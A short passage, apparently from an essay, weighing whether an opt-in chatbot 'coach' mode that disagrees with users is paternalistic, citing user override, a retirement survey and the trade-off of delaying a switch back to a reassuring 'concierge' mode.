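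One objection is that the mode is paternalistic, because a company would be deciding what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see brief reasons whenever the chatbot disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. The retirement survey gives their answer some support, because far more people expected to benefit from a penalty if they chose it themselves.

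Letting people switch the mode off makes it less paternalistic but may also make it less useful. Someone may choose the coach in the morning because she wants to stop looking for reassurance, then switch to the concierge at 2 a.m. because she wants reassurance again. A developer could delay the switch by a day to protect her earlier choice, but that assumes the earlier choice was the right one.
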